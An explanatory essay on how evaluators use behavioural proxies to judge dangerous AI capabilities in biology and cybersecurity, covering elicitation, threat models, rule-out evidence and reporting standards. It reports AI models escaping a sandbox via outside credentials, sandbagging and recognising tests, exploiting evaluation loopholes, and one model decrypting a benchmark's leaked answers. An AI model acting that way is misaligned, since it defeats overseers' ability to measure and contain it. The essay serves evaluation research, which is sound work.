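# Developing better behavioural proxies for dangerous AI capabilities

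## What behavioural proxies are and what decisions rest on them

A behavioural proxy is a safe, observable task whose result evaluators use as evidence about a dangerous capability that they do not test directly. That capability, the real-world ability to cause or enable harm, is called the target capability. AI developers, government institutes and independent testing organisations rely on proxies to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems, or could do serious damage acting on its own. A direct test would require the harm itself or something close to it. For example, no ethics board would let volunteers try to release a pathogen with a chatbot's advice. Evaluators therefore choose a harmless task that seems to draw on the same skills and infer the target capability from how the model performs.

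Practically every useful assessment of a model currently relies on its behaviour. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Declare and Justify* that training shapes a model's abilities without anyone specifying them, so developers learn what a model can do by trying it, and even then they may miss something. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) add in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that researchers understand the internals of models too poorly to assess safety from them rigorously.

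The practice is recent. In 2023, Toby Shevlane and colleagues argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should test models both for dangerous capabilities and for any inclination to use them. In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues described an early programme of such tests, run on Google's Gemini models, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. The WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark, released the same year, consists of several thousand multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security.

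### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define a capability, roughly, as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried. A propensity is a behavioural tendency. A model that knows enough to instruct a would-be weapon-maker but refuses every such request has the capability without the propensity. A refusal during a test is therefore no evidence of inability, so evaluators who want to measure capability often test a version of the model that has had less safety training.

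One of Anthropic's recent tests measures propensity, or what a model tends to do. The company placed its Claude models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and the newer Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 is the stronger model, so the drop probably reflects a lower propensity to escape rather than a lost ability.

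Proxies for capability come in four main kinds, which differ a good deal in cost and in their distance from the harm.

Knowledge questions are the cheapest behavioural proxy. An evaluator might ask why an experiment needs a control sample, offer four answers, and count how many questions like this the model gets right. The WMDP benchmark uses this multiple-choice format.

In an agent task, the model is given tools and must complete a job that takes many steps. In Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark, for example, the model has to find 1,829 software vulnerabilities that people have already found and published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%.

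A simulated environment puts the model in a mock-up of the setting where harm would occur. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (2026), published with the model, describes an evaluation that scores how well a model plans and runs a covert influence campaign in simulation. Anthropic ran it on a variant of the model with reduced safety training.

Of the behavioural proxies, trials with human participants most closely resemble the harmful use itself. People attempt a demanding but harmless project with the model's help, and graders judge what they produce. If a comparable group works with only existing tools, the difference between the groups' results is the uplift, meaning how much more people can achieve with the model than without it.

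### From a score to a decision

Three inferences separate a test result from a decision about a model, and each can fail while the others hold.

Evaluators infer an ability from behaviour on a task. This inference needs construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that evaluators say it measures. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give an example from psychology, where a questionnaire on extraversion is useful only if people who score high on it also behave like extraverts. The inference also needs external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions of the test. For example, somebody had already found every flaw in the CVE Rediscovery set. The 89.6% score is good evidence about flaws of that sort, but a claim about undiscovered flaws in a network with alert defenders needs further argument.

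To infer a risk from an ability, evaluators need a threat model, which describes who would cause a harm, by what steps, with what resources and against what defences. A capable model adds little danger if the people who would misuse it cannot obtain the materials, or if they could manage well without it. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises discussions in a network that the institute coordinates, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The members agree that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they start, and should set out their justifications and uncertainties whenever they use results to support claims about the real world. They have left open whether evaluations should use risk models at all.

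Finally, the developer uses a capability threshold to turn the risk into a decision. This threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such rules if-then commitments. For example, if a model can meaningfully assist novices in making certain weapons, then the developer tightens security, restricts access and monitors use. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Most such frameworks are voluntary, although the European Union and California, among others, have begun to write parts of them into law.

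### The five steps in developers' safety plans

Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, examined the plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and drew out of them what appears to be a standard process for catching danger in models that do not exist yet. It has five steps, shown here with an invented case from computer security:

1. Assess the threats that future models could pose. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to break into the network of an electricity company.
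2. Determine precursor capabilities, which would appear before the dangerous one. A model that can break into a defended network can presumably find simple flaws in ordinary programs.
3. Design proxy tasks for the precursors, such as a set of practice programs with known flaws.
4. Attempt to get the model to do the tasks.
5. If the model ever shows the precursor capability, stop development or deployment until sufficient precautions are in place.

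For a model that already exists the process is shorter. Evaluators skip the precursor and design tasks that bear on the threat itself.

The whole procedure depends on two premises, which Barnett and Thiergart examine in a companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024). One is that a model that does not demonstrate a capability in evaluations probably cannot cause harm with it. The other is that evaluators will see precursor capabilities before the dangerous ones arrive, and early enough to act.

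Early warning requires precursor abilities to appear before dangerous ones, with enough time between them for tests to detect the precursor. A model will likely manage basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, but nobody has a general method for establishing which abilities must come before which. Barnett and Thiergart describe several ways for the warning to fail. The gap between precursor and danger may be shorter than the interval between two rounds of testing. The two may also appear together because a third factor produces both, such as a better training algorithm or a better way of prompting and equipping an existing model. These improvements may require no increase in computing power, so a developer that schedules its tests by the amount of computing it has used could miss them. A developer could show that its forecasts are reliable by building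 a record of correct ones, but no such record existed when the two papers appeared, and Barnett and Thiergart doubted that enough generations of harmless models remained in which to build it.

### Why absence is harder to establish than presence

The premise that failure implies inability concerns what evaluators call rule-out evidence, which is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Rule-in evidence is evidence that a model has one. To show how their requirements differ, let P stand for "the model can do the proxy task" and D for "the model can do the dangerous task".

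To show that a model has the dangerous ability, D, evaluators must show that P is true and that P implies D. A single genuine success establishes P. Showing that P implies D is harder, because a task that can be passed only with the dangerous ability has to be nearly as demanding as causing the harm itself.

Ruling out the danger requires that P is false and that D implies P, so that any model that can do the dangerous task could certainly do the proxy. Barnett and Thiergart make this second requirement their condition for a valid proxy. It fails whenever the model can cause the harm without the skill being tested. The bigger problem is showing that P is false. A failed attempt shows that the model did not do the task with those prompts, tools and number of tries. It becomes evidence of inability only after thorough elicitation, which means trying to get the model to show its full ability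 through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training.

Barnett and Thiergart cite a case that shows how much a weak attempt to elicit a model's abilities can understate them. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one common class of flaw. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. The figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and to 100% with several. Treating the original 5% as a ceiling would have understated the model's ability by a factor of twenty.

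Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's capabilities but never upper bounds. This is hard to dispute logically, but how much it matters in practice depends on the threat. If the worry is misuse, evaluators only need to get further with the model than any attacker would, not find the limit of what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart grant that this is possible in principle if evaluators have advantages that outsiders lack, such as access to the model without its safety training and permission to train it further on the dangerous skill. Evaluators lose this advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and it is much safer to assume they have it against amateurs than against a state. To make a usable claim that a capability is ruled out, evaluators therefore need to specify an attacker and a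 level of effort. Evidence could support the claim that a novice with a month and ordinary tools will not get the model to do something, but not the broader claim that the model cannot do it.

No such yardstick exists for a model that acts on its own initiative, because the model may use abilities that its evaluators never drew out. It may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. Sandbagging usually requires evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested.

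Ruling a capability out also requires different tasks from ruling it in. An easy component task is useful for ruling a capability out but nearly useless for ruling it in, and the reverse is true of a task close to the harm. As models improve, they pass the easy tasks, often until the test saturates, meaning that scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes between models. The developer can then no longer use the test to argue that its model is safe, but it has not shown that the model is dangerous either. Several developers were in this position in 2025. According to Bengio and colleagues, these developers released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

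### Two decisions from November 2026

OpenAI's framework has two levels for cybersecurity. Bengio and colleagues summarise High as the ability to amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical as the ability to introduce unprecedented new ones. OpenAI first rated a model Critical on 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*. By the company's account, Astra can, given suitable tools and access, discover unknown flaws and work out attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without human direction. GPT-6 Cyber, whose predecessor was rated High, received the second Critical rating on 5 November, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported. OpenAI restricted the model to a small group of vetted customers, with wider access for approved security professionals to follow. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained the model to stay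 within the scope that researchers set. This training targets the model's propensity and leaves its capability intact.

The results OpenAI published alongside that rating hardly count as proxies. Its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity, and to help develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. These are OpenAI's own figures, though Mozilla's classification is an outside check on some of them. Computer security allows this sort of rule-in evidence because researchers can find real flaws and report them to the software's maintainers without harming anyone. Evaluators still have to infer what an attacker would achieve against a defended organisation.

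Nothing comparable is possible in biology. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers capabilities relating to the synthesis of known chemical or biological weapons, and its CB-2 threshold covers novel ones. In September Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities, applied expanded biological safeguards, and judged that the model fell short of CB-2. It also judged that Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November with Fable 5.2, fell short of CB-2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to all users and blocks most biology research tasks, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

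Part of the evidence came from a trial with human participants. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the findings from Anthropic's system card. Participants used the model to work on harmless stand-in scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in the 16 hours available without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work.

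That is a rule-out argument, and it rests more on the model's poor judgement than on any lack of knowledge or speed. It may well be correct. thezvi agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have crossed the line. The objection is fair, because without that number outsiders cannot tell how much margin remains. Anthropic has also updated its threshold for novel weapons, according to the policy changes listed in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The 15 days and the participants' statements are guesses about what would have happened without the model, which a comparison group would have measured.

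### The evaluation gap

All of this is subject to what Bengio and colleagues call the evaluation gap, meaning that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". They report that test scores often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice, because tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. Tests can also miss dangers, and they report that models have become more prone to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Their evidence stops at the end of 2025, and the trend has continued since. Help Net Security reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

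Because proxies err in both directions, evaluators cannot correct for the gap by adding a fixed safety margin to every score. They need to know each proxy's predictive validity, which is how well its scores predict results on a measure closer to the harm. Finding this out requires a validation study, which might compare a model's scores on biology questions with how well novices do in a laboratory when they use the model.

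## Stating the harm and the claim before choosing a test

Before evaluators can check whether a proxy predicts something closer to the harm, they have to say which harm they mean and who would cause it, because the same result can matter a lot for one threat and very little for another. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* gives an example from August 2026. Researchers used language models trained on genetic sequences to generate thousands of candidate bacteriophage genomes, made and tested nearly 300 of them, and recovered 16 working viruses. The work took expert researchers, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. The result is therefore relevant to a threat model about a well-equipped laboratory, but evaluators can learn very little from it about a novice.

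### From a threat model to measurable steps

CSIS describes an actor climbing a ladder to a gate. The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, and the ladder is whatever the actor can use to get there, such as expertise, money, equipment and contacts. Some actors already have most of what they need, and a model may provide some of the rest. On this view, a skill is dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to the harm. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment does not supply the centrifuges or the uranium.

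CSIS lists six things that an evaluation should establish. They appear here with the invented case of a criminal group that attacks an electricity company:

1. The harmful outcome and the threshold for it. The group cuts off a town's power for a day.
2. The actor and what the actor already has. Four people have ordinary programming skills, a little money and some stolen passwords.
3. The bottleneck that the model removes or weakens. None of the four understands the company's control software.
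4. The resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. With the model, the group learns the software in a month instead of a year.
5. The human work and physical constraints that remain. The group still has to get past the company's monitoring, and engineers can restore power by hand.
6. Whether the same capability also helps the defence. The company can use the model to find its own flaws first.

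To make this measurable, evaluators can write the path to the harm as a sequence of steps, counting each defence as a step the actor has to get past. For each step, they then need to estimate how often this actor would succeed with existing tools and how often with the model. A test is worth running if it reduces the uncertainty in one of those estimates, preferably at a step where the model could make a large difference.

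### Why success on an easy step is weak evidence

Suppose that a path has five steps, and that an actor with existing tools succeeds at them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that success at one has no bearing on success at another. The chance of completing all five is then the product of the five numbers, which is 0.005, or 0.5%. The effect of a model depends on where it helps:

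| Help from the model | Chance of completing all five steps | Multiple of the chance without the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 1 |
| Perfect help on the first step | 1% | 2 |
| Each probability rises by 0.1 | 2.2% | 4.3 |
| Perfect help on the third step | 5% | 10 |
| Perfect help on every step except the third | 10% | 20 |

If an actor can already complete a step with probability *p*, perfect help on that step multiplies the chance of overall success by 1/*p*. For a step the actor already completes half the time, a model's help can at most double that chance. A perfect score on a test of that step is therefore weak evidence of danger.

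A poor score on the same test is also weak evidence of safety. The actor can often do the first step unaided, so a model that is useless at that step but excellent at the third still raises the chance of success tenfold. The proxy fails Barnett and Thiergart's condition for ruling out danger here, because the actor can cause the harm without the model having the tested skill.

Evaluators should test more than the hardest step. In this example, improving every step by ten percentage points does more than perfect help on the first step, although a test of any single step would show only the ten-point improvement. Perfect help on the four easier steps also does more than perfect help on the hardest one.

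### When the steps depend on each other

Steps in a real project are rarely independent, partly because people who are good at one part of a technical project tend to be good at the others. Suppose that one group in ten is highly competent and succeeds at every step. The other nine never succeed at the third step, but succeed at the fourth about 33% of the time and at each of the rest about 44% of the time. Averaged over all groups, the five probabilities are the same as before. But the chance of completing the whole path is now 10%, because every competent group completes it and no other group does.

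The value of the model's help also changes. Perfect help on the third step raises the total from 10% to only 12.6%, whereas the independent calculation gave a tenfold increase. Perfect help on the first step adds nothing, because every group that needs it will fail at the third. An evaluator who multiplied the averages would have underestimated the danger without the model by a factor of twenty and greatly overestimated the model's relative effect.

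Evaluators can reduce this error in two ways. They can estimate the chance of success at each step among actors who have completed the earlier ones, which makes the multiplication valid whether or not the steps are independent. They can also define the actor narrowly, so that the average does not mix experts with beginners.

Good work at one step can also make a later step easier. If perfect help on the first step also raised the third from 0.1 to 0.3, perhaps because a better plan avoids a later mistake, the total would rise from 0.5% to 3% instead of 1%. Repeated attempts can also raise the total. An actor who can try the third step ten times, with an independent 10% chance each time, has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, which raises the total to 3.3% without any model. This assumes that failures set the actor back little, go unnoticed, and don't all have the same cause.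 A model that explains why an attempt failed could therefore be more useful to a patient actor than one that gives good initial instructions, so the threat model should specify how much time the actor has.

### What eight developers tested and disclosed

Developers' published tests have covered some steps much better than others. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed what eight developers had published about biological risk by June 2025. Anthropic had recently released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

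Automatically graded questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The most common were three public tests, WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test. Ho and Berg thought that WMDP's questions often resembled a science quiz. LAB-Bench measures how useful a model is as a research assistant in biology generally. One part asks models to spot errors that its designers inserted into published laboratory protocols, which is an odd proxy for misuse because an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg found the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the three. It asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work, and expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

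Most public multiple-choice tests of biology, including WMDP and LAB-Bench, had largely saturated, but the virology test had not. OpenAI's o3 had the best score on it, 43.8%, about twice the experts' average but far from full marks. Anthropic had called the test saturated because its model outscored the experts, but Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake.

Disclosure varied widely. Ho and Berg found no information from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek on whether these companies had run such tests. Meta reported that it had tested its Llama 4 models but gave almost no details. OpenAI described four biological evaluations for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, and Anthropic described ten for Opus 4.

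Even Anthropic's account was hard to interpret. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement, or 125%. That score is impossible if the maximum is 100%, and Anthropic had not stated the maximum. Ho and Berg accept that publishing the grading criteria might help an attacker, but publishing the range of possible scores seems unlikely to.

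The tests also left two sceptical arguments largely unanswered. One is that written tests omit hands-on laboratory skill. The other is that an attacker needs a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg reply that many people already have access to such facilities, and that an attacker may not need them. They conclude that the tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic's precaution was largely justified because the tests could not rule this out.

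Suppose, in the five-step example, that the sceptics are right that the hardest step is physical and that no model can help with it. Even with perfect help on every other step, the actor would still fail nine times in ten. Such a model would be far from letting any amateur succeed, but it would raise the actor's chance of success to twenty times the original.

Since the review, xAI, one of the four developers that had published no assessment, has published methods and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Stronger biological safeguards have also become more common. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the same rating to all three models in the GPT-5.6 family, including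 the cheapest. For Anthropic, the difficult decisions now concern novel weapons.

Researchers have also tested hands-on work. CSIS reports that a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. The argument about access to laboratories and materials remains open, and CSIS still regards such access as the main constraint in biology.

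### What a test measured and what a developer assumes

Test results often support safety claims less directly than they seem to. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, proposes that readers of AI evaluations ask two questions she learned to ask about scientific papers as a biochemist: what did the experiment measure, and what claims does that support? Her example is a drug that leaves cells with less of a certain protein. The researchers may want to say that the drug suppresses production of the protein, but the cells might instead be breaking it down faster. The experiment measured only the amount of protein, so the researchers would need another experiment to support the claim about production.

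Some LAB-Bench questions test whether a model can find a mistake planted in a written protocol. Batalis points out that success on these questions is not direct evidence that the model can help a user whose experiment has failed. The user may not know which stage went wrong, and the written protocol may contain no mistake. The two abilities probably overlap, but an evaluator who infers the second from the first is relying on an assumption.

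In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify every assumption behind their evaluations, and that outside experts review the assumptions and justifications. They list three assumptions for existing models: evaluators have considered all the relevant threats, the proxy tasks are valid, and elicitation was adequate. Claims about future models require seven more, including that evaluators can forecast capabilities accurately. If the justifications are inadequate, they propose that development stop. Developers could still run the tests and learn from them, but could not use them to argue that a model is safe.

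Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the three assumptions for human misuse. They currently see no way to justify them for a model that acts on its own, because it might notice routes to harm that no person has considered.

The proposal's weakness is its penalty. Barnett and Thiergart also hold that developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions well, so a regulator who enforced the rule strictly would have to halt much of frontier development, which makes governments unlikely to adopt it. Requiring developers to declare their assumptions is still useful without the penalty, because critics can then see exactly which premise to attack.

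Anthropic has voluntarily adopted part of this practice. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* sets out the company's case on misaligned models as numbered claims, one of which is that its threat modelling is sufficient. The report also lists reasons the case might fail, such as that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It gives only about two pages to the claim about threat modelling, though Barnett and Thiergart consider this kind of claim the hardest to defend.

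### The STREAM reporting standard

Other researchers have turned these demands into a checklist. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose 28 criteria for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and they consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria fall into six groups:

- the relevance of the test to a threat
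- how evaluators built and graded the test
- elicitation
- the model's performance
- the human or other baseline for comparison
- the interpretation of the results

A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for satisfying it partially, and nothing otherwise.

The criteria on threat relevance require a developer to name the type of actor, the route to misuse and the ability of concern. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a small group whose members have at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. For full credit, the developer must also say which scores would count as evidence that the model has or lacks the ability, and whether the developer chose those scores before running the test. In another example, a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A higher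 score is only minor evidence that the model has this ability, because the questions are multiple-choice and much easier than real laboratory work.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to state the purpose of a test and the situations it is meant to inform, and to document the metrics, data and procedure. If some details would be dangerous to publish, a developer can leave them out without losing credit, provided it shows them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body confirms the relevant facts in the report.

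STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a developer could earn full marks for a candid account of a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. Grading only the reporting is sensible, because outsiders cannot judge the quality of a test until they know what the evaluators did.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports, all published before STREAM existed, because they were among the most detailed available. At least one of the reports partially or fully satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria assessed, but no single evaluation came close to that. The best evaluation in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

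These omissions could change what a reader concludes. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the rest, although the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on an easier version of the virology test, in which each question had a single correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model must choose every correct answer. This revealed an improvement that the easier version had concealed, with o3 scoring 44% and o1 scoring 35%.

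### The result that would have changed the conclusion

All three reports failed the same seven criteria. The most serious gap is that no developer specified which results would have overturned its conclusion. If a developer could have reconciled any score with its decision, the score did not support the decision. Developers can also change the threshold after seeing the results, perhaps without noticing, and they have a commercial reason to do so.

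McCaslin and colleagues give a sample of a better statement, in which the developer agrees to raise its risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. The conditions include the model beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks, novices improving by at least 30 percentage points with the model's help, and most of an expert panel calling for stronger safeguards. The developer gives the conditions to the British and American government institutes before testing begins.

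A fixed rule could be falsely precise, since tests saturate quickly and evaluators understand new ones poorly. The sample largely addresses this problem by combining several kinds of evidence. A developer could also depart from its rule if it explained why.

The criticism still applies to Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2, at least as thezvi describes it. Anthropic did not make clear what result would have crossed its threshold for novel weapons, so readers of the 32-participant trial cannot tell how feasible a plan would have had to be to change the company's decision. In thezvi's view, the company gathers a lot of data and then forms an overall impression. He thinks this usually produces good decisions, but doubts that it would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

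The trial's low feasibility scores are also hard to interpret, because some of the model's apparent weakness may come from poor elicitation. Participants reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model's ability. Before the trial, Anthropic could have committed to treating, say, a feasibility score of 6 out of 10 from any team as grounds for stronger safeguards, and to repeating any session in which the tools failed.

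## Designing tasks and checking that scores are earned

Committing to a score in advance helps only if models can't earn it without doing the task. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), who build cybersecurity evaluations at Pattern Labs, wrote that the field still lacked a clear definition of a good test. But designers face familiar choices, and they can often predict which way each choice will distort the score.

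### Multiple-choice and open answers

A program can grade thousands of multiple-choice questions in minutes. These questions test whether a model recognises a correct statement, and guessing inflates the score. A model that knows the answers to 60% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score about 70%, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. Designers can correct for random guessing, but this is harder when a model first eliminates the implausible options.

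Asking for every correct statement leaves less room for luck. If a question lists five statements and at least one is true, a guesser has one chance in 31. This may partly explain why the harder version of the Virology Capabilities Test separated o3 from o1 when the single-answer version did not. Anthropic has warned that even changing the arrangement of the answer options can shift results (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

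Open-ended questions resemble misuse more closely than multiple-choice questions do, because a person seeking help does not supply four candidate answers. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats a four-choice score as an upper bound on what a model can recall unaided in an open-ended answer. This is reasonable in most cases, and it makes a low multiple-choice score more informative than a high one. The bound does not hold for a model with a search tool, because the model can look up what it cannot recall.

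Jin and colleagues also tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology, scoring each for knowledge, resistance to persistent attempts to extract harmful answers, and how usable any harmful answers were. The correlations between these scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. These estimates are rough because they come from only twelve models, but a knowledge score looks like a poor substitute for measuring how usable a model's harmful answers are.

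### Single prompts and long tasks

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many older evaluations treated models like chatbots. They asked a model questions as a user would. Such tests are quick to run, but they don't show whether a model can plan, use tools and finish a job.

Suppose a task has 20 steps and the model cannot recover from a mistake. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes the task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task 82% of the time. A developer who tests the model only on short questions might dismiss the improvement of four percentage points as noise and miss that success on the long task has more than doubled.

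Long tasks cost far more to build and run, so evaluators have fewer of them and the results are less precise. The 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points when a model passes half of 1,000 independent questions, but about 22 points when it passes half of 20 tasks. Agents are also harder to evaluate because, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes, they change their surroundings and adapt to intermediate results, so a chance event early in a task can affect the rest of it.

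### Clean and realistic environments

A clean environment contains only what the task requires, so evaluators can repeat the test exactly and usually tell why a model failed. But it leaves out obstacles that matter in practice. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites web-navigation tests in which pop-ups and checks that the user is human held agents back even as their other abilities improved. A clean version would have overstated what those agents could do on the real web. It could also understate their ability if it left out tools that a real user would have.

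Realistic environments take more work to build and contain. Some tests run with a model's normal safeguards off. Ryan reports that after its own incidents, Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. It added live monitoring to the web-search tests that still needed a connection.

According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a test setting that one generation of models takes for real may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. OpenAI is writing about propensity tests, where a model that recognises the test may behave differently. In a capability test, the corresponding worry is that the model will deliberately underperform.

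### Public and private items

Making a test public lets anyone run it, compare models on it and look for mistakes, but it also lets the answers spread. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) is about a test of how well models find obscure information online. Answers had leaked onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and software forums, so a model could come across them while searching. In some cases Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Keeping the test out of the training data would not have prevented this, because the model found the material during the test.

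For this reason, Gray Swan keeps the test items private in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models perform on the company's safety tests. Secrecy makes a high score more believable, but it also stops outsiders from finding questions whose official answers are wrong. A sensible compromise is to publish the method and some sample items, and show the full set to an independent body. The STREAM standard already takes this approach to details that are too dangerous to publish.

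### Automatic and expert grading

Automated tests can check whether code runs, but code that passes them can still be poor. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. For written answers, evaluators must choose between experts, who are slow and expensive, and another language model as the judge.

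Jin and colleagues compared an AI judge's scores with those of three experts. The experts agreed closely with one another, and the judge ranked the answers in a broadly similar order. But on a 100-point scale, the judge overrated models' resistance to harmful requests by 23.8 points compared with the experts, and the harmfulness of their answers by 18.4 points. Jin and colleagues use the judge only to rank models, which is the right use for it. If a developer set a threshold using expert scores and then applied it to the judge's scores, a model could cross the threshold without having changed.

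AI judges may also favour longer answers or models from their own developer, according to warnings from Anthropic reported in Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A judge may pass a response as safe because it includes a warning, even though it also contains harmful information. Experts can measure these errors by grading a sample of the answers, which costs much less than grading them all.

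### Anthropic's advice of November 2026

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, makes recommendations on many of these choices. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, "rather than measuring specific capabilities", so some of its advice applies only to tests of how a model responds to requests.

Anthropic considers refusal rates misleading on their own, because a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well while failing people who need support. It recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful compliance. It also recommends testing whole conversations, because people often extract harmful information gradually. Business Standard describes a test in which another model plays a user who presents a romance scam as an attempt to find a partner for a widowed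 relative. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

Evaluators should not count a refusal as a wrong answer in a capability test, because that makes the model look less capable than it is.

Other recommendations apply equally to capability tests. Anthropic advises evaluators to define what they want to measure before testing, to involve experts in both the subject and measurement, and to use fresh and varied test items. It also advises them to check AI judges against people, report statistical uncertainty, and record the configuration so that others can reproduce the result.

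Anthropic also distinguishes observational tests, which record how a model behaves, from causal tests, which check whether an intervention changed that behaviour. By that distinction, the claim that Mythos 5.2 saved its users days of work is causal, but the company's trial, which had no comparison group, was observational.

### Tasks that reject correct work

SWE-bench gives a model a real problem from a software project and runs automatic tests on its solution. The original version had vague instructions, tests that were too specific, and tests that could fail because of the computer's set-up. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

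That review missed some flawed tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from the cleaned set that its o3 model had not consistently solved. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the solution, and others checked for features that the instructions had not mentioned.

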